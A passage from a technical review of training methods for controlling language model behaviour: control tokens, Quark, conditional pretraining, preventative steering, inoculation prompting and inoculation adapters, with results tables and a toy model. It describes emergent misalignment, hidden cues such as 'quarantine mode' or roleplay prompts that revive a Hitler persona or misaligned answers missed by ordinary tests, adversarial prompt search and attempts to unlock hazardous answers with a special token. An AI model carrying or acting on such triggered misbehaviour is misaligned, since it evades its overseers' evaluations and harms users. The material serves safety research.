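The first large model of this kind used labels that already came with the text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion weights from scratch on 140 GB of text, with a control code at the start of every sequence. The code named the source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a violent scene with the code for horror stories and a satisfied customer's comments with the code for reviews. The codes could also be mixed. A dieting forum's code followed by a translation prompt produced text about weight loss that alternated between English and German.

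These are chosen examples, not measurements, and none of the codes marked toxicity. Developers still use source labels, though mostly for other reasons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model report, describes labeling each text with its type, language, domain and source so that the model learns more from the same data.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used labels based on a score instead, and retrained an existing model, GPT-2 Large, which has about 770 million weights. Their method repeats a loop:

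1. The model continues each of 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The Perspective API scores the continuations, which join a growing pool.
2. A program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five equal groups. Each group has its own reward token, from *r*₁ for the most toxic fifth to *r*₅ for the least toxic.
3. The model trains on continuations from every group, each with its group's token in the input.
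4. The model samples new continuations with *r*₅, and the loop starts again.

The training step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},r_k)\big)\Big]$$

where *k* is a randomly chosen group and *Dᵏ* holds its continuations. The first term teaches the model what each token means. The second penalises the new model for departing from the original one, and β sets its strength. Without it, the model could lower its toxicity by drifting into strange but harmless text.

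Each token marks a continuation's rank in the pool rather than a fixed score. As less toxic text is added, a continuation that was once in the top fifth may fall to the middle fifth, so *r*₅ comes to represent less and less toxic text without anyone changing a threshold.

Lu and colleagues tested the resulting model on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each. DAPT trains a model further on non-toxic text alone, and PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that used the same reward.

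| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

On story-writing prompts, which played no part in training, Quark lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.572 to 0.193.

The Perspective API supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so some of this gain could come from exploiting the classifier's errors. Human raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with PPO on the main test set, each model's text was judged less toxic in 12% of pairs. Quark clearly improved on GPT-2, but these ratings give little reason to prefer it to PPO. The table also compares models with different weights, so measuring the token's own contribution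 would require running the retrained model with *r*₁ and *r*₅ on the same prompts.

### Labels during pretraining

Quark begins with a model that has already learned to write toxic text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead added the labels during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. They call this conditional training. Their model had 124 million weights, all trained from a random start on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The classifier Detoxify scored each sentence. Leaving about 1% of sentences unlabeled slightly improved the model's general abilities.

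The researchers then sampled text from the conditional model with the "good" token and prevented the model from producing either token. The average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without labels, a thirteenfold reduction. General ability hardly declined. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the conditional model averaged 71.4 and the model trained without labels averaged 72.1, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. The conditional model's text was somewhat less varied.

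To test whether early labels matter, Korbak and colleagues also trained models without labels for the first 50% or 90% of training and with labels for the rest. Neither did as well as the model trained with labels throughout. The same was true for leaking personal information, where the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. But the models that started late also saw fewer labelled sentences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of having more labels.

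The "good" token did not make the model safe from hostile users. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that drew out offensive text. The worst prompt it found gave an average toxicity of 0.96 on the ordinary model and 0.16 on the conditional one, and scores were still rising after ten rounds. Training the model to give toxic sentences a low probability made it more robust against toxicity but damaged its general ability more.

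A model of 124 million weights is tiny by current standards, and there is little evidence from large models. Google's technical report on PaLM 2 (2023) described using control tokens for toxicity, and Korbak and colleagues mention that PaLM 2 obtained good results with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining text. However, *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, criticises the report for omitting the details needed to repeat the work. The report names the Perspective API as its classifier but gives neither the threshold nor the length of text scored, and it says little about the tokens. It shows that a major developer used the method, but is weak evidence of how well the method works.

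Labels can also be ordinary words. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) tested two kinds of label, a toxicity score beside each text and an introductory sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post". The scores cut toxicity probability by 54% and the sentences by 61%. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then compared both with a model of one billion weights trained without labels. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, average toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with scores and 19.0 with sentences. On RealToxicityPrompts, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with scores and 30.1 with sentences. A label may therefore reduce toxicity much less on some kinds of prompt than on others.

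### A tag for harmful text only

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, dropped the "good" token. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights from scratch, mostly on educational web pages, code and mathematics, and inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of their length. The model learns to assign the tag a higher probability around harmful text, and a search procedure called SafeBeam uses this probability to steer the output. As the model writes, SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations, discards the half after which the tag is most likely to come next, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

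The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. All the models scored near zero after ordinary safety training. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Such fine-tuning can undo safety training even though the problems are harmless.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
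| Original text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated fully safe | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus the tag and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The paper's main result is the fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, but the tag and SafeBeam account for only 11.6 of those 30.4 points. Maini and colleagues also report about 30% for a model trained with the tag only during later fine-tuning, and conclude that the tag must be introduced during pretraining. That comparison looks unfair because the later-tagged model had ordinary pretraining, while the 8.4% model also benefited from the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons.

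Two studies from 2026 give better evidence on timing. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varied when safety data was introduced during pretraining. With SafeBeam, the model was safest after mathematics fine-tuning when the data was included from the beginning. With ordinary sampling, starting at the beginning or 20% of the way through worked well.

Castillo and colleagues used 844 labels instead of two, each standing for a feature of the coming text. Their 3-billion-weight model, trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens, reads the labels through a separate channel that the user's text cannot alter. In one test, they steered models towards a concept and then let an attacker train a four-vector soft prompt to remove it. Their model kept 81% of its score for expressing the concept. Two versions of Pythia, a model of similar size that learned to follow such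 signals only in fine-tuning, kept 33–42% under this and a related attack. Before the attack, one of those versions had followed the signal more strongly than the new model, so in this comparison early training made the model more robust but did not give stronger control.

In a smaller experiment, control was stronger and more robust in a 400-million-weight model with the separate channel than in a matched model without one. But an attacker who can change the model's internal activations weakens this control about as much as any other kind. The experiment also tested general concepts rather than toxicity.

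### Why keep toxic text?

Control tokens need toxic text in the training data, and many developers would rather remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal data out of pretraining before any safety training. Supporters of control tokens answer that a model has to see toxic text to recognise and avoid it. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% when Maini and colleagues kept only the safest text fits this argument.

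Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. Their theory concerns how far the model's internal direction for toxicity overlaps with its directions for other features. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as

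$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a direction of length one. If entanglement is 0, pushing activations away from toxicity leaves every other feature alone. If it is 0.8, a push of size 1 moves some other feature by 0.8. In a toy model, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. In Olmo, simple classifiers that read the activations detected toxicity slightly better on average after training with 4chan.

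The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting 30 attention heads (separate parts of the attention step) along computed directions. Loss here means the average prediction loss on ordinary web text, so a rise indicates damage to the model.

| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
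| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |

Without steering, 4chan data made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic on both tests than the model trained without it, and their losses were almost the same. In the last two rows, where the damage is similar, the model with 4chan data did much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data and shrank beyond that.

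This is good evidence for keeping some toxic text, but it is not evidence for control tokens in particular. Li and colleagues used no learned token and kept the weights frozen while steering. A written request to be respectful also worked better on the model trained with 4chan data, lowering its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.08 to 24.84. The clean model's score barely changed, from 31.15 to 31.00. A developer who plans to train only a prompt might therefore want toxic text in pretraining just as much.

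Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, found a similar pattern with dangerous biology. They trained a 14-billion-weight model to refuse hazardous questions but answer them after a special token. By varying the share of correct answers in the training, they changed how much hazardous knowledge the model retained. Models that retained more were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones about viruses, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs).

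*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Its models could still tell medical text from other text after medicine was filtered out of their pretraining data, apparently because they could separate familiar material from unfamiliar. The paper suggests that toxicity is harder to recognize after filtering. Toxic sentences consist mostly of words that a filtered model has seen in other contexts, so they do not look unfamiliar. For toxicity, the case for keeping some of the text seems stronger than the case for filtering it out, although Korbak and colleagues found that filtering worked well, second only to labels.

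### The cost of labelling

Running a model takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train it on the same text. A classifier with *n* weights therefore adds a fraction of about *n*/(3*N*) to the computation needed to pretrain a model with *N* weights. Korbak and colleagues used a classifier as large as their model, which adds about a third. For a model with 11 billion weights, the same classifier would add 0.4%.

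Richer labels take far more computation to produce. Castillo and colleagues obtained their 844 features by running a 4-billion-weight model over the training text. They kept this to 5–10% of their computing budget by labelling a small dataset and repeating it nearly ten times during training. They attribute a small loss in general ability to this repetition. Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining.

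Labelling text for toxicity takes less work than repeating pretraining, which a developer must do whenever they want a new label. Quark avoids this by retraining a finished model, though it still has to generate and score new text in every round. The results from labelled pretraining are of little practical use to a developer who doesn't plan to pretrain a model.

### Errors in the labels

Suppose 2% of a million sentences are toxic. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

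| Label | Toxic sentences | Harmless sentences | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 2,000 | 931,000 | 0.2% |
| "Bad" | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |

A model that learned these labels perfectly would still write toxic sentences 0.2% of the time with the "good" token. That is down from 2%, but further training on the same labels could not lower it. Most sentences labeled "bad" would be harmless, but this matters less because the model still learns from them, while a filter with the same error rate would throw away the 49,000 harmless ones.

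Korbak and colleagues counted a sentence as "good" only if Detoxify put its probability of being toxic below about 0.06%, a threshold so strict that their "bad" group must have included many innocent sentences. The strictness helps keep toxic text out of the "good" group, but it also makes any subject the classifier wrongly associates with toxicity rarer in the model's writing. Detoxify also scored the finished model, so the test would not have revealed such errors.

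Lee and colleagues tested how the threshold affects the balance between safety and usefulness. On multiple-choice questions, the balance was best when they marked 40.5% of the sentences in a collection of biology papers. When they marked fewer, the model answered more hazardous questions correctly, and when they marked more, it became less accurate on harmless questions about viruses. The best share was higher, about 64.5%, when the model wrote its own answers, so a threshold tuned on one format may not suit another.

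### Selecting the "bad" token

A model trained this way has an unwanted mode that a single token can switch on. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can reserve the token for its own software. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a user types the token into a question anyway. Their model refused 86.3% of hazardous questions without the token and 88.8% with it. Typing the token did not lower the refusal rate because training had tied the hazardous answers to a token at the start of the response, where users cannot write. When the software split the typed token into ordinary pieces, the model refused 97.3% of the questions.

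None of this protects a model whose weights are public, since anyone who runs it can insert any token anywhere. Keskar and colleagues released CTRL in full with a code of conduct that they acknowledged had no legal force.

How much this matters depends on what the token unlocks. Someone who wants insults from a public model hardly needs a special token, since Korbak and colleagues got a toxicity score of 0.96 from an ordinary model with an abusive prompt. The token matters more for instructions for making a pathogen, because a filtered model may not contain them at all, while a model trained with a "bad" token would make them available to anyone who holds the weights.

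## The case for training with a guidance vector and then removing it

Developers keep using control tokens after training, but with preventative steering and inoculation prompting they remove the guidance once training ends, so the finished model needs no special input. These two methods seem backwards because the guidance pushes the model towards the behaviour the developer wants to avoid.

This method suits training data that mixes useful content with unwanted behaviour. Suppose a set of customer-service chats would teach a model about a company's products, but many of the replies are rude. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce both the facts and the rudeness. If a vector already makes the model rude during training, the model predicts the rudeness well from the first step, so the weights have little error to correct there. The weights mostly learn about the products,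 and removing the vector afterwards should remove the rudeness. ProMoT, which trains a soft prompt before the weights, uses similar reasoning to keep a model from specialising in one task's answer format.

### A toy model

Two numbers are enough to show when this reasoning works and when it fails. The model below is only an illustration. Let the log-odds of a toxic reply be

$$\ell = b + cs$$

where *b* stands for the weights, *c* is a guidance value, and *s* is 1 when guidance is on and 0 when it is off. The probability of a toxic reply is 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), so log-odds of 0, 2 and 4 mean 50%, 88% and 98%. Both *b* and *c* start at 0.

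Suppose every training reply is toxic, guidance is always on, and fitting the data requires log-odds of 4. Since *b* and *c* enter the sum in the same way, they receive the same gradient, and with equal learning rates both end at 2. Removing the vector after training it jointly with the weights achieves very little here, because the remaining log-odds of 2 still make 88% of replies toxic.

If the trainer instead fixes *c* at 4 before training, the total is correct from the start, so *b* stays at 0. Removing the guidance then returns the model to its original 50%, so the vector kept the data from changing the weights but did not improve them.

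Improvement needs something more, such as clean data or an overly strong vector. If toxic examples carry the marker (target 2) and clean ones don't (target −2), the clean examples force *b* to −2 and the toxic ones then force *c* to 4. If instead *c* is fixed at 6 and all the data is toxic, *b* has to fall to −2 to bring the total back to 4.

| Training | *b* | *c* | Toxic with guidance | Toxic after removal |
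|---|---|---|---|---|
| All toxic, both values learned | 2 | 2 | 98% | 88% |
| All toxic, *c* fixed at 4 | 0 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| All toxic, *c* fixed at 6 | −2 | 6 | 98% | 12% |
| Marked toxic, unmarked clean | −2 | 4 | 88% | 12% |

In every row, the model is still very toxic when guidance is on.

### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied it closely with an "evil" trait and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion weights. Their procedure has four steps:

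1. The model answers questions that invite malicious replies, once with a system prompt that requests an evil persona and once with a prompt that requests the opposite. A judge model filters the answers.
2. The researchers compute a steering vector from the average difference between activations on the two sets.
3. During fine-tuning, they add this vector to the output of layer 20 at every token, normally at strength 2.
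4. They remove the vector and test the fine-tuned model.

Training changed only a LoRA correction. In one training example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolating the person. After training, a judge scored 200 replies for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. The table also includes inoculation prompting, the text version of the method.

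| Training data | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Intensely evil | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

A stronger vector gave more protection. On the intense data, the score fell from 63.3 at strength 1 to 2.8 at strength 9. But strong vectors also blocked harmless learning. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, an undefended model learned to use capitals almost perfectly (99.4%). Steering at strength 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and stronger settings prevented it entirely. So a developer who wants a model to learn the useful parts of a dataset can't just raise the strength.

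The direction of the vector matters too. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place, and a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) left 95%.

A more practical test comes from Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. Teaching a model facts it doesn't know can also teach it to state things it has no basis for, because from the model's side a new fact and an invention look alike. The researchers fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 events from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, and the model also began to invent more. They then compared two ways of bringing invention back down to its original level:

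| Method | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone, invention not reduced | 93% |
| Steering away from invention when the model is in use | 37% |
| Steering towards invention during training, then removing the vector | 79% |

Preventative steering lost 14 points, compared with 56 for steering at inference time. Steering at inference time also harmed general knowledge, which preventative steering left almost unchanged.

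Chen and Arditi also applied the vectors while fine-tuning on harmless medical data. Scores for sycophancy and invention fell from above zero in the original model to about zero. The same thing happens in the toy model if the data show the trait at its original level and the vector adds more, because training has to lower *b* to compensate. The model again kept its general knowledge, but Chen and Arditi did not test refusals, which the audit *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined.

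### Inoculation prompting

Computing a steering vector requires access to a model's activations, which customers of a commercial service don't have. Inoculation prompting needs only a sentence of text during training, which the trainer leaves out when the model is used. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested the method mainly on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published which weights that service changes.

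The first experiment used answers to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers wrote in Spanish and in capitals even in unrelated conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the examples began with an instruction to capitalise instead, the trained model answered in Spanish in ordinary lower case.

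The second experiment separated the two habits. Half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and a model trained on them without instructions answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Tan and colleagues then added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only. In the test, the resulting model never answered in Spanish and reliably answered in French. When they marked the French half instead, the model answered in Spanish. This matches the last row of the toy table, where the unmarked examples determine what the model does without the marker.

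The more serious application is reducing emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, may start to praise Nazis. Tan and colleagues trained models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause this effect. Broad misalignment fell sharply on all three, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour they were trained on.

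Anthropic has used inoculation prompting at much larger scale, in its production reinforcement learning. It cut emergent misalignment from cheating on tasks by 75–90%, according to a summary in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

The wording of the instruction matters a lot. For insecure code, a general instruction about malice worked, as did a specific one about subtle errors, but a similarly worded instruction that left out the errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, although "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct instruction to capitalise. An instruction therefore seems to work by eliciting behaviour the model already associates with it.

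### Why a good prediction leaves less to learn

Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put this reasoning into a formula. Write *C*₀ for a neutral context and *C*ₛ for one with the instruction, and let *q*(*y*) be the probability of reply *y* that the training signal calls for. Leaving out a scaling constant, the push that training still has to give to *y* is

$$\log\frac{q(y)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid C_s)}=\log\frac{q(y)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid C_0)}-\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid C_s)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid C_0)}$$

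The last term is the instruction's contribution. Suppose an insult has probability 0.01 in the neutral context and 0.2 after the instruction, and matching the training data requires 0.4. Without the instruction, the change in weights must raise the insult's log-probability by log 40, or 3.69. The instruction raises it by log 20, or 3.00, so the weights only need to add the remaining 0.69.

Measurements by Grant and colleagues support this account for prompts but not for steering. On the evil data, the untrained model's average loss was 3.70 per token. Inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.36. The steering vector at strength 2 raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did, but still protected the model. Steering lowered the loss only at strengths up to 1, where it protected the model less.

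The researchers looked for another explanation in the gradient. Before any training, they measured whether the loss pushed layer 20's activations towards the evil direction (positive values) or away from it (negative values).

| Condition | Push along the evil direction |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0122 |
| Inoculation prompts | 0.0023 |
| Steering vector | −0.0214 |

Prompts brought the push close to zero, while steering reversed it because the vector supplied more of the trait than the data called for. Training then began to correct the excess, as in the toy model with *c* fixed at 6.

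Grant and colleagues then changed the gradient by hand, without any vector. When they forced its evil component to point away from the trait, a model trained on evil data for one pass scored 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing it towards the trait produced a score of 97.7 even with harmless data. So this component can cause or prevent the trait, but it isn't the whole mechanism. Deleting it during preventative steering weakened the protection, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2, and deleting it during inoculation prompting made no difference.

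The two methods also differ on a model that is already evil. When such a model was trained on more evil data, steering left its score 61.0 points lower than undefended training did, while a set of three inoculation prompts left it only 0.7 points lower. The toy model suggests a plausible reason. If *b* is already 4 and a vector adds another 4, the total overshoots, and training lowers *b* to correct it. But asking an evil model to be evil changes its replies very little, so there is no overshoot to correct.

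Steering is not always the better method. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompts reduced the evil score to 0.9, while steering reduced it only to 55.8. With Qwen2.5-7B, steering did little to stop the model from learning to invent facts (the score fell from 99.3 to 86.0).

Steering does have an advantage when the developer wants to reverse the effect and strengthen a behaviour. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani fine-tuned a 24-billion-weight Mistral model on equal parts Spanish, French and German. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the finished model speak much more Spanish, as the toy model predicts for a negative *c*. Training with the matching instruction, never to speak Spanish, reduced Spanish instead, perhaps because mentioning a behaviour can evoke it even in a prohibition.

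### Steering vectors as a training signal

The vector can also represent something harmless, such as the style of a written solution. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, used computed vectors to help models learn mathematics. A model that trains on someone else's solutions has to learn their style and layout along with the reasoning. The researchers wanted a vector to supply the style so that the weights would mainly learn the reasoning.

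For each training question, they took the reference solution and one the untrained model wrote. They averaged the model's activations over each solution at a middle layer, then subtracted the average for the model's own solution from the average for the reference. During training, they rotated the activations slightly toward the resulting vector at every answer token. They removed the vectors for testing, so any gain had to come from the trained weights, which in the supervised runs were a small LoRA correction.

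The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.14 |
| One average vector for all questions | 62.85 |
| A separate vector for each question, added | 62.93 |
| A separate vector for each question, by rotation | 64.14 |
| Random vectors, added | 54.82 |

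The runs with random vectors rule out the possibility that any disturbance during training would help. The fairest comparison is with the run that scored 62.93, because both added vectors at the same strength rather than rotating the activations. Repeating the main comparison with three random seeds gave a somewhat smaller gain, from 58.81 to 62.75, but still many times larger than the variation between seeds.

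Adding the vector at inference lowered performance. An ordinarily fine-tuned model's score fell from 59.14 to 44.43, and a model trained with the vector also did better without it. The vector evidently doesn't steer this model well towards correct answers, so its benefit must come from how it changed the training.

Chen, Vyas and colleagues call this offloading. They found that training with the vector changed the model's activations almost at right angles to the vector, while ordinary training moved them partly along it. This is consistent with the weights not learning the change that the vector already supplied. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers propose a causal test but did not run it.

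The method improved results in 11 of 12 combinations of three Qwen models and four datasets. The exception was the smallest model on programming problems, where accuracy fell from 47.0 to 45.6. Code that passes its tests can look very different from the reference solution, and the vector towards the reference pointed partly away from the direction associated with passing. Building the vector instead from passing and failing programs raised a larger model's score from 64.8 to 66.0. The default layer also worked poorly for Llama, so the method needs some tuning for each model family.

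The largest gains came when a small model learned from the long worked solutions of a reasoning model. On harder mathematics, accuracy rose from 18.1 to 33.5, averaged over three seeds. Those solutions differ most from the small model's own writing, so there is more style for a vector to supply.

### Suppressed, or only waiting for a cue?

Critics of inoculation prompting explain its success differently. If every bad training example begins with the same sentence, the model may learn to behave badly when it sees that sentence. Tests that omit the sentence would then fail to detect the bad behaviour the model has learned.

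The toy model shows how easily this can be mistaken for suppression. In the first row of the table, both values start at 0. If *c* learns nine times as fast as *b*, training ends with *c* at 3.6 and *b* at 0.4. Removing guidance then lowers the share of toxic replies from 98% to 60%, even though the marker had no meaning at the start. This can happen with fixed text too, because training the weights can change how the model responds to a sentence.

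Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with various system prompts. A prompt telling the model to be a maximally truth-seeking AI brought back misaligned answers. The same prompt didn't have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

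A second experiment gave a more extreme result. The training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked their name in that format, models trained without inoculation answered Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models almost never did, but when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, nearly all the answers were Hitler. Even the instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona in a substantial share of answers.

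With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate at which models claimed to be Hitler varied from 0% to 90% between runs. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only close copies of that prompt brought it back.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps to explain which prompts act as cues. Prompts whose activations are closer to those of the training context tend to revive the behaviour more strongly, and this similarity predicts the effect better than textual similarity does. In the toy model, a look-alike prompt would correspond to a value of *s* between 0 and 1. With *b* at 0 and *c* at 4, setting *s* to 0.5 gives 88% toxic replies.

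Ordinary tests can miss learned misbehaviour whether or not the developer used an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also diluted insecure code with harmless conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests, but 25% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code.

### How much of the effect is conditional?

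Most of the protection comes from the meaning of the prompt rather than from its use as a cue. Grant and colleagues found that random sentences left 97% of the evil score in place and neutral instructions 95%, while instructions to be sycophantic left 66% on average, with large differences between individual prompts. But when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training, most of the evil that remained after either defence also disappeared, so some of what the model learned was tied to the context.

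A developer can weaken the cue by varying the wording, but varied prompts also protect less. In the sycophancy experiment by Grant and colleagues, single fixed prompts lowered the score from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, while a rotating set of three lowered it only to 41.1.

Another remedy is to let the model write its own training answers while the inoculation prompt is present, as usually happens in reinforcement learning. The prompt then accounts for the answers more completely. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with false answers to trivia questions. With the training prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own false answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Milder and opposite versions of the prompt no longer triggered misaligned answers in the model trained on its own. A similar change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so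 the remedy isn't dependable.

Steering vectors add no sentence to the text that could act as a cue. In most settings, Samyani found smaller conditional effects with preventative steering than with inoculation prompting; in one, the effects were about equal. A commenter on the post objected that two of the comparisons rest on eight test questions and on misalignment rates of 1.4% and 2.6% before any defence. That criticism seems fair for those two settings, but the language and sycophancy experiments, where the effects are much larger, are better evidence.

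### A new token as the guidance vector

Ordinary words come with associations that later prompts may share. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, therefore added a new token to the vocabulary of a model with 120 billion weights. They trained all the weights on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a "quarantine" mode that the token names, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, then tested it without the token.

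This is full joint training, because the stage that gave the token its meaning trained both the vector and all of the model's weights. The share of misaligned answers fell from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions like those in the training data and from 0.41 to 0.17 on other tests. Models also kept harmless behaviors from the same data, such as answering in German.

The token didn't prevent conditional behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues told the finished model in ordinary words, without the token, that it was in some other mode.

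| Model and test prompt | Advice questions | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Token-trained, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Token-trained, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Token-trained, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Token-trained, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| No token training, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The word "quarantine" undid almost all of the benefit. None of these prompts had a noticeable effect before the risky-advice training, so the model had learned during that training to misbehave in contexts that merely resembled the token's.

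Standard inoculation prompting did better than the token on the advice questions and about as well on the other tests, without the extra training stage. The token was also sensitive to its settings: using six times as many documents raised misalignment on advice questions to 0.38, and the same recipe failed on a 30-billion-parameter model. The token had one clear success, in reinforcement learning that rewarded only harmful advice. The model trained on the broadest set of documents stayed near zero misalignment in every run of that test, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one.

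### When a model refuses the prompt

Inoculation prompting is particularly weak against toxic replies. A safety-trained model may refuse to write hate speech even when a prompt requests it. The prompt then doesn't elicit the trait, so the weights have to learn all of it from the data. Riché and colleagues tested this case on data that contained hate speech in capital letters, with the goal of keeping the capitals but not the hate speech. Inoculation prompting failed to suppress the hate speech.

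Their alternative replaces the prompt with a removable LoRA correction. They first train one correction on examples of the unwanted trait from a different source, then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second correction on the mixed data. At the end they discard the first, called an inoculation adapter, and keep the second. This suppressed the hate speech. The inoculation adapter is a change to the weights rather than a guidance vector, but it plays the same role as the fixed *c* in the toy model, and it requires only that training can produce the trait.

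It also worked in two other cases where prompts could not bring out the trait. In one, the training answers were in French written in a secret code. The models learned to answer in French without reliably learning the code, although the training data contained no uncoded French. Preventative steering succeeded in two of the three cases.

Across nine experiments, inoculation adapters had the best observed trade-offs between suppressing an unwanted trait and keeping a wanted one, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell how much better they were. The plain version left fewer and weaker cues than inoculation prompting, but kept less of the wanted trait than either prompting or steering. A version with trained gates, which adjust how strongly each correction acts, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less and left more cues.

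## Can a prompt alone produce the behaviour?

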